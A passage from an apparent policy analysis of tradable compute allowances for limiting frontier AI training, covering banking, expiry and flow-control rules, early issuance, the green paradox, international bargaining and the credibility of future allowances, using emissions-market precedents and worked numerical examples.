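The authority would also have to close a gap that Hasegawa and Salant point out in most programmes. Companies have to hand over permits only once a year, or even once every three years, so they can pollute first and find the permits later. A large training run may take two months. If a developer could train in January and buy allowances in December, the authority would discover a shortfall only after the model existed. The authority should therefore require developers to set aside allowances before a run begins and settle any difference afterwards.

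### What companies saved in the sulphur dioxide market

Developers wouldn't save all their allowances, because they need new models to sell. The US sulphur dioxide programme gives some idea of what companies do when they can save as many allowances as they like. Its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the dirtiest power stations. Companies knew in advance that a much tighter limit on emissions, covering most other power stations, would begin in 2000.

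Ellerman and Montero report that companies saved 11.65 million allowances in the first phase, or 30 percent of those they received. The companies cut emissions by about twice as much as the law required. Economists call the total stock of saved allowances the bank. Early forecasts of its size ranged from 2 million to 10 million, and in 1995 one consulting firm predicted 15 million.

Many observers, including Ellerman and Montero, thought companies had saved too many allowances. To check, the two calculated how many companies would have saved if they had minimised their costs over time. Assuming a real interest rate of 4 percent and expected growth of 0.65 percent a year in the emissions that would have occurred without the programme, the calculated bank closely matched the actual one through 1999. Companies then drew the bank down by about 3.2 million allowances from 2000 to 2002, according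 to the paper's yearly figures, although the paper also gives a total of 3.7 million. Under the original assumptions, they would have used 4.8 million. Lower interest rates explain part of the difference, and companies may also have expected a tighter cap.

Ellerman and Montero conclude that the saving was "reasonably efficient". This is a fairly weak test, since plausible interest rates and growth forecasts imply quite different amounts of saving. It also covers only the cost to companies, not the harm from emissions in particular years. They warn that the result held up despite bad forecasts partly because of features unique to this programme. A compute authority shouldn't assume that developers would save the right amount.

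If A and B saved 30 percent of their allowances in years 1 and 2, they would have 90 extra units in year 3 and could use 490 units for training instead of 400. They have less reason to save than the power companies did, because their caps are rising. But that could change quickly if they expected a tighter cap. In 2004 the price of sulphur dioxide allowances tripled after the government proposed cutting the cap by two-thirds in two steps, starting in 2010. If a compute authority announced a similar cut, developers would start saving at once, and their saved allowances would weaken the new cap when it took effect.

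### Chips as a second limit

A can use saved allowances only if it has enough chips. At the chip speed used in the example, one unit takes about 800 chips running for a year. Training with 400 units in year 3 would take about 317,000 chips, and training with 700 would take about 555,000.

A developer would do better to rent the extra 238,000 chips for the year, or take them from inference, than to buy them and leave them idle until then. Bornstein and Bedi put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the chips would cost about $7 billion, while the 300 saved allowances are worth $3 billion at the invented price of $10 million each. Bornstein and Bedi also estimate that a company like OpenAI performs around 10^27 FLOP of inference a year, equal to the whole year 1 cap of 100 units.

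Developers can therefore save allowances without leaving chips idle. In the years when A trains less, it can use its chips to serve customers and buy more chips with the revenue. In year 3 it can move them to training, though its users would get worse service. Some inference chips will be too slow or too poorly connected for a large run, but saving allowances gives developers a legal way to move the rest to training all at once.

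Critics and defenders of Plan A have debated Kokotajlo's worry about the hardware that would build up before an agreement to slow AI collapsed. One critic argues that this hardware could make the resumed race more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. Without the agreement, a chip shortage might have kept AI systems from rapidly improving their own software, but after years of adding chips, that shortage would be gone.

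A more sympathetic reader of the plan doubts that speed is the main source of danger. On this view, researchers would have spent the extra years learning how to make AI systems safe, so they would resume the race better prepared, and people would have some control over its pace. Both arguments could be right. Which matters more depends on how much researchers learn about safety in each year of delay and how much companies add to their hardware. If hardware quadruples every year while safety research moves slowly, a long agreement that collapses could leave everyone worse off.

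Allowances matter mainly while the agreement is in force, because nobody needs them to train after it collapses. Developers who had saved many allowances could suddenly increase their training without breaking any rule, and rival governments might mistake this for the start of a race.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. If A and B can save an allowance for only one year after its vintage, they can use at most 600 units for training in year 3 instead of 700. The benefit is greater under a flat cap, where a stockpile could not raise training above twice the cap however long the system lasted. Auditors would also have fewer old declarations to keep open.

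But developers would train more as the expiry date approached, to avoid wasting allowances. Something similar happened in a programme that limited summer emissions of nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, in the northeastern United States from 1999 to 2002. *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004), a discussion paper by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how companies learned that 1999 allowances would become worthless after the 2002 season. The companies used them up even where the rules required two allowances per ton of emissions, and fewer than 600 remained at the end. A rush to use compute allowances could cause the burst of training that the expiry date was meant to prevent.

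A limit on holdings is more direct. If a developer could carry over at most 20 percent of the allowances it receives in a year, A and B could take only 40 units into year 3, for a total of 440. The limit would burden small developers most. Without it, a newcomer that receives 10 units a year and needs 30 for a competitive model could save for three years. With it, the newcomer could accumulate at most 12 on its own and would have to buy the other 18, probably from A or B. The authority could exempt small holders, but then it would have to stop A from spreading allowances among subsidiaries.

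If the main worry is one very large run, the authority could set a ceiling on the compute used to train any one model. With a ceiling of 100 units, A could not use its 420 units on a single model, but it could still train four models of 100 units each. This targets the danger better than a limit on saving does, and it gives developers less reason to save. But if methods improve threefold each year, the ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds annually to keep effective compute per model constant. The authority would also have to track all the compute that goes into the same weights over several years. The ceiling would also stop a careful developer from training a large model even if that model would have been safe.

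#### Changing what saved allowances cover

Another option is to let developers save freely but change the value of what they save. Kling and Rubin proposed an exchange rate between years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a company that saves one permit gets 1.05 permits a year later, and a company that borrows one owes 1.05. This rewards waiting, which suits a pollutant that does the same damage per ton every year.

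For compute, the rate would instead have to shrink saved allowances over time. If methods improve threefold a year, a year 1 allowance should cover only a third of a unit in year 2 and a ninth in year 3. Even if A and B saved everything, they could then train with at most 478 units in year 3. Applying the same rate to borrowing would be a mistake, because a developer that borrowed one unit from year 2 would give up only a third of an allowance. The authority would need to set a separate rule for borrowing or ban it.

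Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, extended the exchange-rate idea to pollutants that accumulate. Hasegawa and Salant report that Leiby and Rubin admit the regulator would need to know how much damage an additional ton does in each year, and that it might prefer to fix each year's permits and forbid saving and borrowing. A compute authority knows even less about the harm from an additional unit of compute than an emissions regulator knows about the harm from an additional ton.

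#### Flow control

The nitrogen oxides programme used a cruder discount called flow control. It applied when the total bank exceeded 10 percent of the season's cap. The rule was

share usable at full value = 10 percent of the cap ÷ total bank

A company could use that share of its saved allowances at the normal rate of one per ton, but it had to hand over two per ton for the rest. In EPA's example, the cap is 300,000 and companies have saved 35,000, so the share is 86 percent. A company with 1,000 saved allowances can use 860 at full value and the other 140 at half value, which covers 930 tons.

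Ten percent of the year 3 cap is 40 units, so if A and B saved all 300 units from years 1 and 2, they could use 40 at full value and 260 at half value, a total of 170. Training in year 3 would reach 570 units instead of 700. The rule never removes more than half of a stockpile, so under a flat cap A and B could still use 205 units for training in year 3, about twice the cap.

The results in the United States were modest. The bank grew every year, from about 44,000 allowances after the 1999 season to about 94,000 after 2002, which was more than 40 percent of the cap. The share of banked allowances usable at full value fell from 50 percent in 2000 to 27 percent in 2002. Emissions stayed below the cap throughout, but EPA says too many other factors were involved to conclude that flow control affected companies' decisions. The successor programme kept the rule. Its web page, *NOx Budget Trading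 Program/NOx SIP Call*, gives a share of 22 percent for the 2008 season, which implies a bank of about 45 percent of the cap.

Companies handed over about 26,500 allowances at the two-for-one rate. About 90 percent of these would soon have become worthless anyway. For the remaining 2,600, the median transaction was only six allowances, so companies may have found it too much trouble to buy other allowances instead. Industrial plants, which had less experience with the market than power companies, accounted for nearly 6 percent of emissions but about a quarter of these 2,600.

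EPA found that the market still worked under flow control. Trading remained active, and saved allowances sold for about $150 to $250 less than current ones. But when a company decided to save allowances, it didn't know how large the discount would be, because that depended on how much everyone else saved. Critics also objected that flow control worked over a whole season, while smog builds up on particular hot days. A yearly rule for compute has the same weakness, since one training run can be dangerous even if the year's total is acceptable. Flow control would work better alongside a ceiling on each model than as a replacement for it.

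### When the government sells early

Governments can also sell allowances earlier than planned. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU decided to raise 20 billion euros through extra sales of carbon allowances for REPowerEU, its plan to end its dependence on Russian fossil fuels. According to the European Commission (2026), 8 billion euros would come from allowances that member states would otherwise have auctioned from 2027 to 2030, and 12 billion from allowances set aside for the Innovation Fund, which supports clean technology.

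The sales began in July 2023. On 22 June 2026 the first part reached its target of 8 billion euros, after the sale of 111,455,000 allowances at an average price of about 72 euros each. The rules required the Commission to stop these auctions at once. S&P Global reported that high carbon prices in late 2025 and early 2026 had brought the money in faster than expected.

Under the theory of banking, an early sale should hardly affect the price if companies are already saving allowances and the total number stays the same, because buyers keep the allowances until they need them and later auctions are smaller. Companies in the EU do seem to be saving. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives a surplus of 1.02 billion allowances for 2025, about nine times the number that member states sold early.

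The early sales may have pushed prices down somewhat, but actual prices don't show their effect separately from other influences. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026), which summarises a report by the EU's financial markets regulator, says the average price rose by 13 percent in 2025, while the sales were under way, and then prices fell by 29 percent over three months in early 2026. The regulator attributed the unusual volatility of those months to uncertainty about future rules, energy costs and the wider economy.

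The Market Stability Reserve complicates the second condition. The Commission will put 190,494,202 allowances into the reserve over the year from September 2026, the amount by which the surplus exceeded 833 million. At that level of surplus, each additional allowance saved reduces later auctions by one. A compute authority that had kept back enough allowances could apply the same rule to stockpiles. If A and B saved 90 units from years 1 and 2, it would auction only 310 for year 3, so that year's training would stay within the cap of 400.

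The EU also set its target as a sum of money, so a lower price would have meant bringing forward more allowances. At 50 euros each, member states would have had to bring forward 160 million instead of 111 million. Compute allowances are likely to be cheapest when traders doubt that the cap will take effect. To raise 1 billion dollars from year 3 allowances, a government would have to sell 100 at 10 million dollars each, or 500 at 2 million dollars each, which is more than the whole cap.

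## What developers and states do before an agreement binds

Nobody needs an allowance until the binding date, but people who expect a limit on training will prepare for it. Developers may use more compute to qualify for a larger share, or hurry to train before the limit starts. They may also lobby for or against the agreement. Governments may stay out of the agreement and wait for better terms. Issuing allowances early affects each of these responses differently.

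| What a developer or state can gain before the limit binds | Effect of issuing allowances early, based on past use |
|---|---|
| A larger share of the allowances, by using more compute | Removes the gain, unless governments reopen the shares |
| Models trained without allowances | Leaves the gain in place, and may increase it |
| Profit from the agreement itself | Adds to it, mainly for those with allowances to sell |
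| Better terms for joining late | Depends on how many allowances the authority has kept back |

### Using compute to win a larger share

Suppose governments are negotiating a limit, have issued nothing yet, and are expected to divide the allowances by each developer's compute use in the year they sign. Let k be a developer's own use, K its rival's use, V the value of all the allowances, and p the chance of an agreement. The developer can expect to receive allowances worth

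p × V × k ÷ (k + K)

One more unit of compute raises this by

p × V × K ÷ (k + K)^2

If p is 0.3, V is $10 billion, and A and B use 60 and 40 units, an extra unit earns A $12 million and B $18 million. B gains more because A has the larger share to lose. A unit of compute costs about $14 million at the chip speed used throughout and a rent of $2 an hour. B would therefore profit from an extra unit of training even if it discarded the resulting model.

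When both developers respond, their efforts largely cancel out. Suppose A and B would normally stop at 60 and 40 units, where the last unit just breaks even, and each further unit loses 0.2 million dollars more than the one before. Once each has adjusted to the other, A uses about 98 units and B about 84. Together they train 82 percent more and lose about 340 million dollars on the extra training, but A's share falls only from 60 to 54 percent.

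If the authority issues the allowances in 2027 on the basis of use in 2025, nothing the developers do after 2025 changes their shares, so an extra unit earns them nothing. This removes the incentive to train more only if developers believe the division is final. If they see a 25 percent chance that governments will reopen it and count later use, a quarter of the incentive returns, or 3 million dollars a unit for A and 4.5 million for B. Total training in the example then rises by 29 percent, which is more than a third of the increase under the full incentive. The increase is more than a quarter because each extra unit gains a developer less as total use grows, and total use grows less when the incentive is weaker.

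Issuing allowances early also protects developers who slow down. Suppose shares instead depend on compute use when the agreement is signed. If A cuts its training from 60 units to 40 while B stays at 40, A's share drops from 60 percent to 50 percent. With the same p and V, this restraint costs A 300 million dollars in expected allowances. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States might limit its own companies first and extend the limits to other countries later. American companies would have good reason to resist this if every year of restraint reduced their share of allowances under a later agreement.

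Governments could get most of this benefit without issuing allowances, by announcing that compute used after a certain date won't count toward future allocations. American fishery regulators set "control dates" like this because fishers otherwise have a reason to catch more before a quota system begins, to build up a "catch history". For halibut off Alaska, regulators based quota on each recipient's best five years of catches between 1984 and 1990. They adopted the plan in December 1991, and fishing under it began in 1995, so catches in the last four seasons under the old rules earned nobody any quota. The precaution indicates that regulators expected fishers to increase their catches to gain quota, but it doesn't show how much more they would have caught.

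A control date can also be challenged in court. For the trawl fishery off the American west coast, regulators chose November 2003, but the quota system didn't start until 2011. Companies that had caught more whiting after the control date sued, and a federal court ordered the government to reconsider whether later catches should count. The government did so and kept the original dates. If a compute authority announced a base year in 2027 but didn't issue allowances until 2030, developers that had grown in between could bring a similar challenge. If it issued the allowances in 2027, holders would also have a reason to defend them, which should make the division harder to reopen.

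### Training before the limit starts

A model trained in December 2029 remains usable after a limit takes effect on 1 January 2030. Suppose A plans a run of 30 units for early 2030. If A instead finishes the run before the limit starts, it saves 30 allowances, worth 300 million dollars at the invented price of 10 million each.

Training earlier means using less efficient methods. If methods improve threefold a year, A needs about 39.5 units to get the same result three months earlier. The extra 9.5 units cost 133 million dollars, so A still comes out 167 million ahead. Six months earlier, it would need 52 units, and the saving would roughly disappear. Rapid progress in methods therefore removes the incentive to train more than about half a year early. But a stricter limit makes allowances more expensive, which makes it worthwhile to train even earlier. At 30 million dollars per allowance,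 A would save money even by training a year early.

Free allowances don't remove the incentive to train before the limit takes effect. If a developer owns 60 allowances for 2030 and avoids using 30 of them by training earlier, it can sell those 30, or save them if the rules allow banking. Issuing allowances early could make developers rush more if it convinces them that the limit will take effect.

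The number of available chips limits how much training developers can rush through before a deadline. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. Developers can thus move chips from customers to training before a deadline. Gan also reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Moving the remaining 27 percent, at most, could increase the compute for those other uses by a little over a third. A longer rush would also require more chips.

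Developers could also prepare in less visible ways. The AI Futures Project considers a rule that would in effect pause training by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. It warns that companies might generate large amounts of training data before the rule starts and use the data when training resumes. Under an allowance system, data generated in 2029 would similarly reduce the compute for which a developer needed allowances in 2030, unless the authority counted the data when the developer used it.

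Issuing allowances early gives an authority one way to discourage developers from rushing to train before the limit takes effect. It could issue allowances in 2027 on the condition that a developer loses one 2030 allowance for every unit of compute it uses for training in 2029 above a stated amount. A developer that moved a unit above that amount from 2030 to 2029 would then need one fewer allowance but also lose one. These effects cancel out however likely the limit is to take effect, because both allowances are worthless if it never does. However, the authority would need a working measurement system a year before the limit, and the condition wouldn't affect a developer with no allowances to lose. Developers would also value allowances with this condition less.

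### The green paradox

Climate economists call this problem the "green paradox", a term from the economist Hans-Werner Sinn. The owner of an oil field or coal mine who expects a future tax or emissions limit to reduce later profits has a reason to sell more fuel now. When many owners do this, the price of fuel falls, people burn more of it, and a policy meant to cut emissions raises them in the years before it starts.

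Postponing a policy can be worse still. In some models, owners sell more when the government announces the policy and again when it delays the start, so total emissions can end up higher than if the government had done nothing.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Going Full Circle*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf describe most of the research that followed Sinn as stylised theory that doesn't try to establish how much the effect matters for policy. Their earlier paper, *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (2014), which they present as the first empirical test of the idea, looked for the effect in the US Acid Rain Program, the sulphur dioxide market whose banking record Ellerman and Montero studied. The law passed in 1990 and its limits began in 1995, giving mine owners more than four years to react.

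Di Maria and colleagues used data on the price, heat content and sulphur content of coal delivered to American power plants. If the theory was right, coal should have become cheaper after the announcement, and power plants should have burned more of it and chosen dirtier kinds. In the 2012 version of the study, they found strong evidence that the price fell and some indication that plants used more coal, but no evidence of a shift to coal with more sulphur. They conclude that the mechanism may have been at work, but that market conditions and other regulations kept it from raising pollution.

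In *Green Expectations* (2017), Derek Lemoine studied energy markets around April 2010, when the US Senate's effort to pass a climate bill collapsed, and concluded that the expectation of the bill had somewhat increased emissions.

Neither case is a close match for training compute. Coal left unburned this year can be burned next year, but an idle hour of chip time is lost. Mine owners hurry to sell before a limit, which lowers the price. Developers would hurry to rent chips, which would raise rents before the binding date and probably lower them afterwards. Power plants also had little use for more electricity than their customers wanted, while developers face no such limit on how much they might want to train, so the coal study offers only weak reassurance to a compute authority.

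Export controls on chips are a more direct comparison. The Chinese technology company Huawei increased its stocks of components and goods by 73 percent during 2019, from about 97 billion yuan to 167 billion. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019 and tightened the rules a year later. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered Nvidia chips worth 5 billion dollars, partly because they feared new controls. About 1 billion dollars was for 100,000 A800 processors due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. The United States extended its controls to the A800 in October 2023, before most of those deliveries were due.

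China's share of chipmaking machine sales at the Dutch company ASML also rose, from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, when a new Dutch licensing rule took effect. ASML said much of the increase came from older orders it could finally fill.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and only part of each increase was stockpiling, because Huawei was growing and Chinese companies wanted chips for the AI boom regardless of US policy. The increases still show how much hardware companies can order within months. Storing chips is a way around export controls because those controls restrict buying. A limit on training restricts use, so a developer would have to run its chips before the limit takes effect, not just own them. The exception is if allowances are shared out according to chips owned, since a stockpile would then earn allowances directly.

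### Whether holders would support the limit

The main argument for issuing allowances early is that owners of future allowances will want the limit that makes those allowances valuable. This is doubtful for developers that intend to use their allowances.

In the earlier example, A's first unit of training is worth 22 million dollars, B's is worth 18 million, and each further unit is worth 0.2 million less. Without a limit, A trains 110 units and B trains 90. Under a cap of 100 units, A trains 60 and B trains 40. Each gives up 50 units, the most valuable worth 10 million and the least valuable almost nothing, and so loses 250 million dollars. If the authority gives A 60 free allowances, their market value is 600 million. But A needs them for training it could have done without permission if there were no limit, so it is still 250 million worse off than it would be without the cap.

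To break even, A would need 25 more allowances to sell, or 85 in all. B would need 65 in all, so together they would need 150, but the cap is 100. Free allowances can make a developer prefer this limit to one with an auction, but they can't make both developers prefer it to no limit.

A and B may also each support a limit because it restrains the other. If every unit that one of them trains costs the other 6 million dollars in lost customers, the cap saves each developer 300 million dollars, more than the 250 million that the developer loses under it.

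*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of competition and adds the risk of a catastrophe. Three AI companies pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much compute to use to make its models more capable. Reaching the end of the period sooner improves a company's chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

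| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75 percent |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who leads the market | 55 months | 12 percent |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6 percent |

Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083 in the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the gap, 0.075, comes from the contest for market leadership. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

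These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their compute into research, which partly explains why the contest plays such a large role. The contest's share of the difference in risk also falls from 91 to 39 percent when the two causes of racing are removed in the opposite order.

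In Gan's formula for the companies' joint payoff, the common rule is worth more than three times as much as racing, because the companies are far more likely to survive. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule could raise the payoff by at most a third. Companies in that position would want a limit even without allowances, but they lack a way to bind their rivals. Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and that a voluntary pledge to keep the common pace wouldn't last because each company would gain by breaking it.

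Investors who hold allowances but don't train models have a simpler interest in seeing the limit take effect. An investor who buys 50 allowances at $2 million each makes $400 million if the limit takes effect and the price reaches $10 million, and loses $100 million if the limit never takes effect. Spreading some allowances among pension funds, universities or the public may therefore build more political support than giving them all to A and B.

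The carbon market offers some evidence that allowance holders have money at stake in negotiations. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) notes that the price of EU allowances fell by 9 percent immediately after the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which produced no binding commitments. Such losses may not make holders effective lobbyists, however. The Waxman-Markey climate bill of the same year promised to give away more than four-fifths of its early allowances, including about 35 percent of the total to the electricity industry, whose main association supported the bill. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. These allowances were only promised, and holders who had already paid for some might have fought harder.

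### What else holders would lobby for

Holders would also have a stake in the size of the cap. Raising it from 100 to 150 units would cut the two developers' combined loss from 500 million dollars to 125 million, so both would lobby for the increase. But in this example it would also lower the market price of an allowance to 5 million, costing the investor with 50 allowances 250 million. Investors would therefore oppose the increase. They would even support a lower cap if the authority reduced future auctions and left existing holdings alone.

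The holders also have different interests in newcomers, because an investor can sell allowances to them, while A and B have to compete with them. All three would object if the authority issued extra allowances to newcomers for free, since that would lower the price. The large developers would probably be the better organised lobby, because each has so much at stake.

People who want some training banned altogether raise a different objection, that a government selling permission to train in 2036 treats that training as a legitimate activity with a price. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued similarly in 1997 that pollution permits remove the moral stigma from polluting. Owners of allowances would also fight a later ban. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the AI Futures Project's Plan A as an agreement in 2029 followed by a pause in frontier development from 2035 to 2040.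 An authority that had sold allowances for 2036 would have to cancel them to carry out that pause.

Supporters of permits can answer that training is already legal, and that an allowance system takes this freedom away from everyone without an allowance. This answer is convincing for the next few years but less so for distant ones, because nobody knows whether training on the scale planned for 2036 will be safe. An authority can avoid deciding this now by issuing allowances only for nearby years. It could also state in each allowance that the allowance gives no right to train a model that other laws forbid.

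### Issuing allowances to bargain from strength

If several governments will negotiate later, each may use its own allowances to improve its bargaining position. Beccherle and Tirole analyse this for climate policy, using a model in which two regions choose domestic policies and then negotiate a global agreement. One of these policies is to issue "forward" allowances, which companies can use only in the later period.

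When regions reach an agreement, each receives what it would have had without one, plus a share of the joint gain. Suppose the United States and China divide the gain equally. The United States issues many training allowances to its companies, and if talks fail, these will lead to extra training that costs the United States 1 billion dollars and China 3 billion (invented figures). Avoiding these losses makes the joint gain from an agreement 4 billion larger, and each country receives 2 billion of that. After subtracting what failure would cost each country, the United States is 1 billion better off for having issued the allowances, and China is 1 billion worse off. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect.

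They also describe how a region prepares partly for the possibility that talks will fail. It would pollute more in that case, so it invests less in pollution control. And if each added unit of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that commits itself to polluting more makes others cut back. Similarly, a country that expects it may have to race to train AI builds the capacity to race, and its rival may then have more reason to slow down.

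A government that has issued forward allowances can in principle issue fewer later, leaving the total unchanged. Beccherle and Tirole give several reasons why it might not. It may want the revenue from selling new allowances, it may give too little weight to existing holders' losses, or it may have to bargain with an industry lobby strengthened by the early allowances. They conclude that delayed negotiations lead regions to issue too many forward allowances. If countries can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty, they should at least agree to limit banking and forward sales.

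This counts against one country issuing allowances early on its own. The problem largely disappears if the United States and China first agree on a total and how to divide it, then issue allowances together. But by then they will have settled the hardest questions, and issuing early will help only with the rest. As a middle course, each country could issue domestic allowances early and declare that any later agreement can reduce them in proportion. Such allowances would do little to strengthen the country's bargaining position, and companies would pay less for them.

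### States that stay outside

Suppose a third country trains 100 units a year outside the agreement and offers to join in year 3 in return for 100 of that year's 400 allowances. If the authority has issued all 400 to A and B, it must raise the cap to 500 or buy back 100 allowances for at least 1 billion dollars. If it has kept 120 in reserve, as in the earlier example, it can accept the offer without doing either. A large reserve therefore makes it easier to admit countries late, but it also makes waiting more profitable for them. The authority could reduce its offer each year, for instance from 100 allowances in year 1 to 60 in year 3. A country could still threaten to stay out, since it can train without allowances until it joins.

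A few billion dollars in allowances may hardly affect whether the largest states join an agreement. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic of the AI Futures Project points out that the plan would give the United States and China the means to destroy each other's computing power. A leader in either country would be accepting a definite vulnerability to avoid a danger that still seems diffuse.

Gan's paper on agreements gives invented values to this choice. A leading country and a follower each decide whether to pause.

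| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance can restart its own programme, which leaves each with a payoff of 1.0. With the values above, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so monitoring is worth at most that much to it.

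The difficulty grows with time because companies keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats catches up faster. It would need 12 months to reach the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The less time the leader has to notice and respond, the more monitoring both countries need. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

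This gives the race for shares another drawback. B gains more from an extra unit than A does, so a rule based on use at signing encourages the follower to catch up before the agreement begins. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. The agreement requires at least 6.9 months, so it would fail on its first day. Basing shares on use in a past year would avoid this incentive.

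The way countries divide the allowances could also lengthen or shorten an agreement. In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter the follower is

log((T − R) ÷ (C − R)) ÷ months to catch up

where C is its payoff from a mutual pause, T from advancing alone and R from a race. If the follower receives more allowances and the leader fewer, so that the follower's C rises to 2.7 and the leader's falls to 2.3, the follower has less reason to cheat. The agreement can then survive until the catch-up time falls to about 5.4 months, more than two years after it began. The leader becomes more tempted to cheat but still complies, as long as its own cheating would take 12 months to succeed, as Gan assumes. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the national values in the model, so the exact dates mean little. But they suggest that a leader might sometimes gain by accepting a smaller share.

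### Talks in late 2026

Negotiations in 2026 have not come close to dividing compute. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later put the number of signatories at over 1,300. The letter concerns the ability to slow down and doesn't propose a particular limit.

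On 29 September, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a set of safety controls and audits with no penalties or limit on speed. Gan doesn't expect it to affect the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to regular talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on their plans to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

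On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Another summit was expected in Miami in December. None of the announced topics is a limit on training. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. That work would have to come before any system of allowances.

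Developers therefore have little reason now to train more just to win allowances. If the chance of an agreement is 2 percent instead of 30 (again an invented figure), an extra unit earns A 0.8 million dollars and B 1.2 million, far below the 14 million it costs. Those earnings will rise if the talks become serious. A closed base year is most useful if governments announce it before that happens, while recent compute use still reflects what developers wanted to train.

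## Whether a future allowance will be honoured

An allowance issued in 2027 can win support for a limit on training only if its owner expects to be able to use or sell it in 2030. The authority therefore wants to promise that it won't withdraw allowances. But it must also be able to stop training if a model or a training method proves dangerous, and in 2027 nobody knows which ones will. A firmer promise leaves the authority less able to act on what it learns later.

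Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who analysed it in 1977, gave the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain and says it won't build flood defences there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is sensible. People can foresee this, so they build. A promise to honour allowances has the same weakness. In 2027 the promise helps win over A and B. By 2031 the limit is in force, and the authority already has what it wanted from the promise and may find good reasons to break it.

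### What doubt does to prices, saving and investment

Suppose an allowance will be worth 100 in three years if the authority honours it, and holders see a 20 percent chance each year that the authority will cancel it. The chance that it survives is 80 percent after one year, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three, so it is worth about 51 today before interest. In general,

value today = value if honoured × ((1 − q) ÷ (1 + r))^n

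where q is the yearly chance of cancellation, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 10 percent interest, the 51 falls to about 38. The next table leaves interest out.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead | Seven years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 | 86 | 77 | 70 |
| 20 percent | 80 | 51 | 33 | 21 |
| 40 percent | 60 | 22 | 8 | 3 |

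The same doubt weakens political support. In the earlier example, the investor's 50 allowances would be worth 500 million dollars if the limit took effect and the price reached 10 million each. If the allowances also had a 20 percent chance of being cancelled each year for three years, their expected value would fall to 256 million, and the investor would have about half as much reason to campaign for the limit. If traders also thought the limit had only a one-in-five chance of taking effect, an allowance would sell for about 1 million dollars, compared with 2 million if there were no risk of cancellation.

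Doubt also makes holders save less. A holder will keep an allowance for another year only if the price it expects, should the allowance survive, is at least

P2 = P1 × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − q)

At 10 percent interest and a 20 percent chance of cancellation, an allowance worth 10 million dollars now must be worth 13.75 million next year to justify saving it, compared with 11 million if there were no risk of cancellation. With a flat cap of 100 units, A and B would save about 43 units in year 1 if they trusted the authority. If they thought there was a 20 percent chance that it would cancel saved allowances, they would save only about 26, and training in year 1 would rise from 57 units to 74. An authority worried about stockpiles might welcome the smaller savings, but hinting at cancellation to slow developers down would first cause them to train more.

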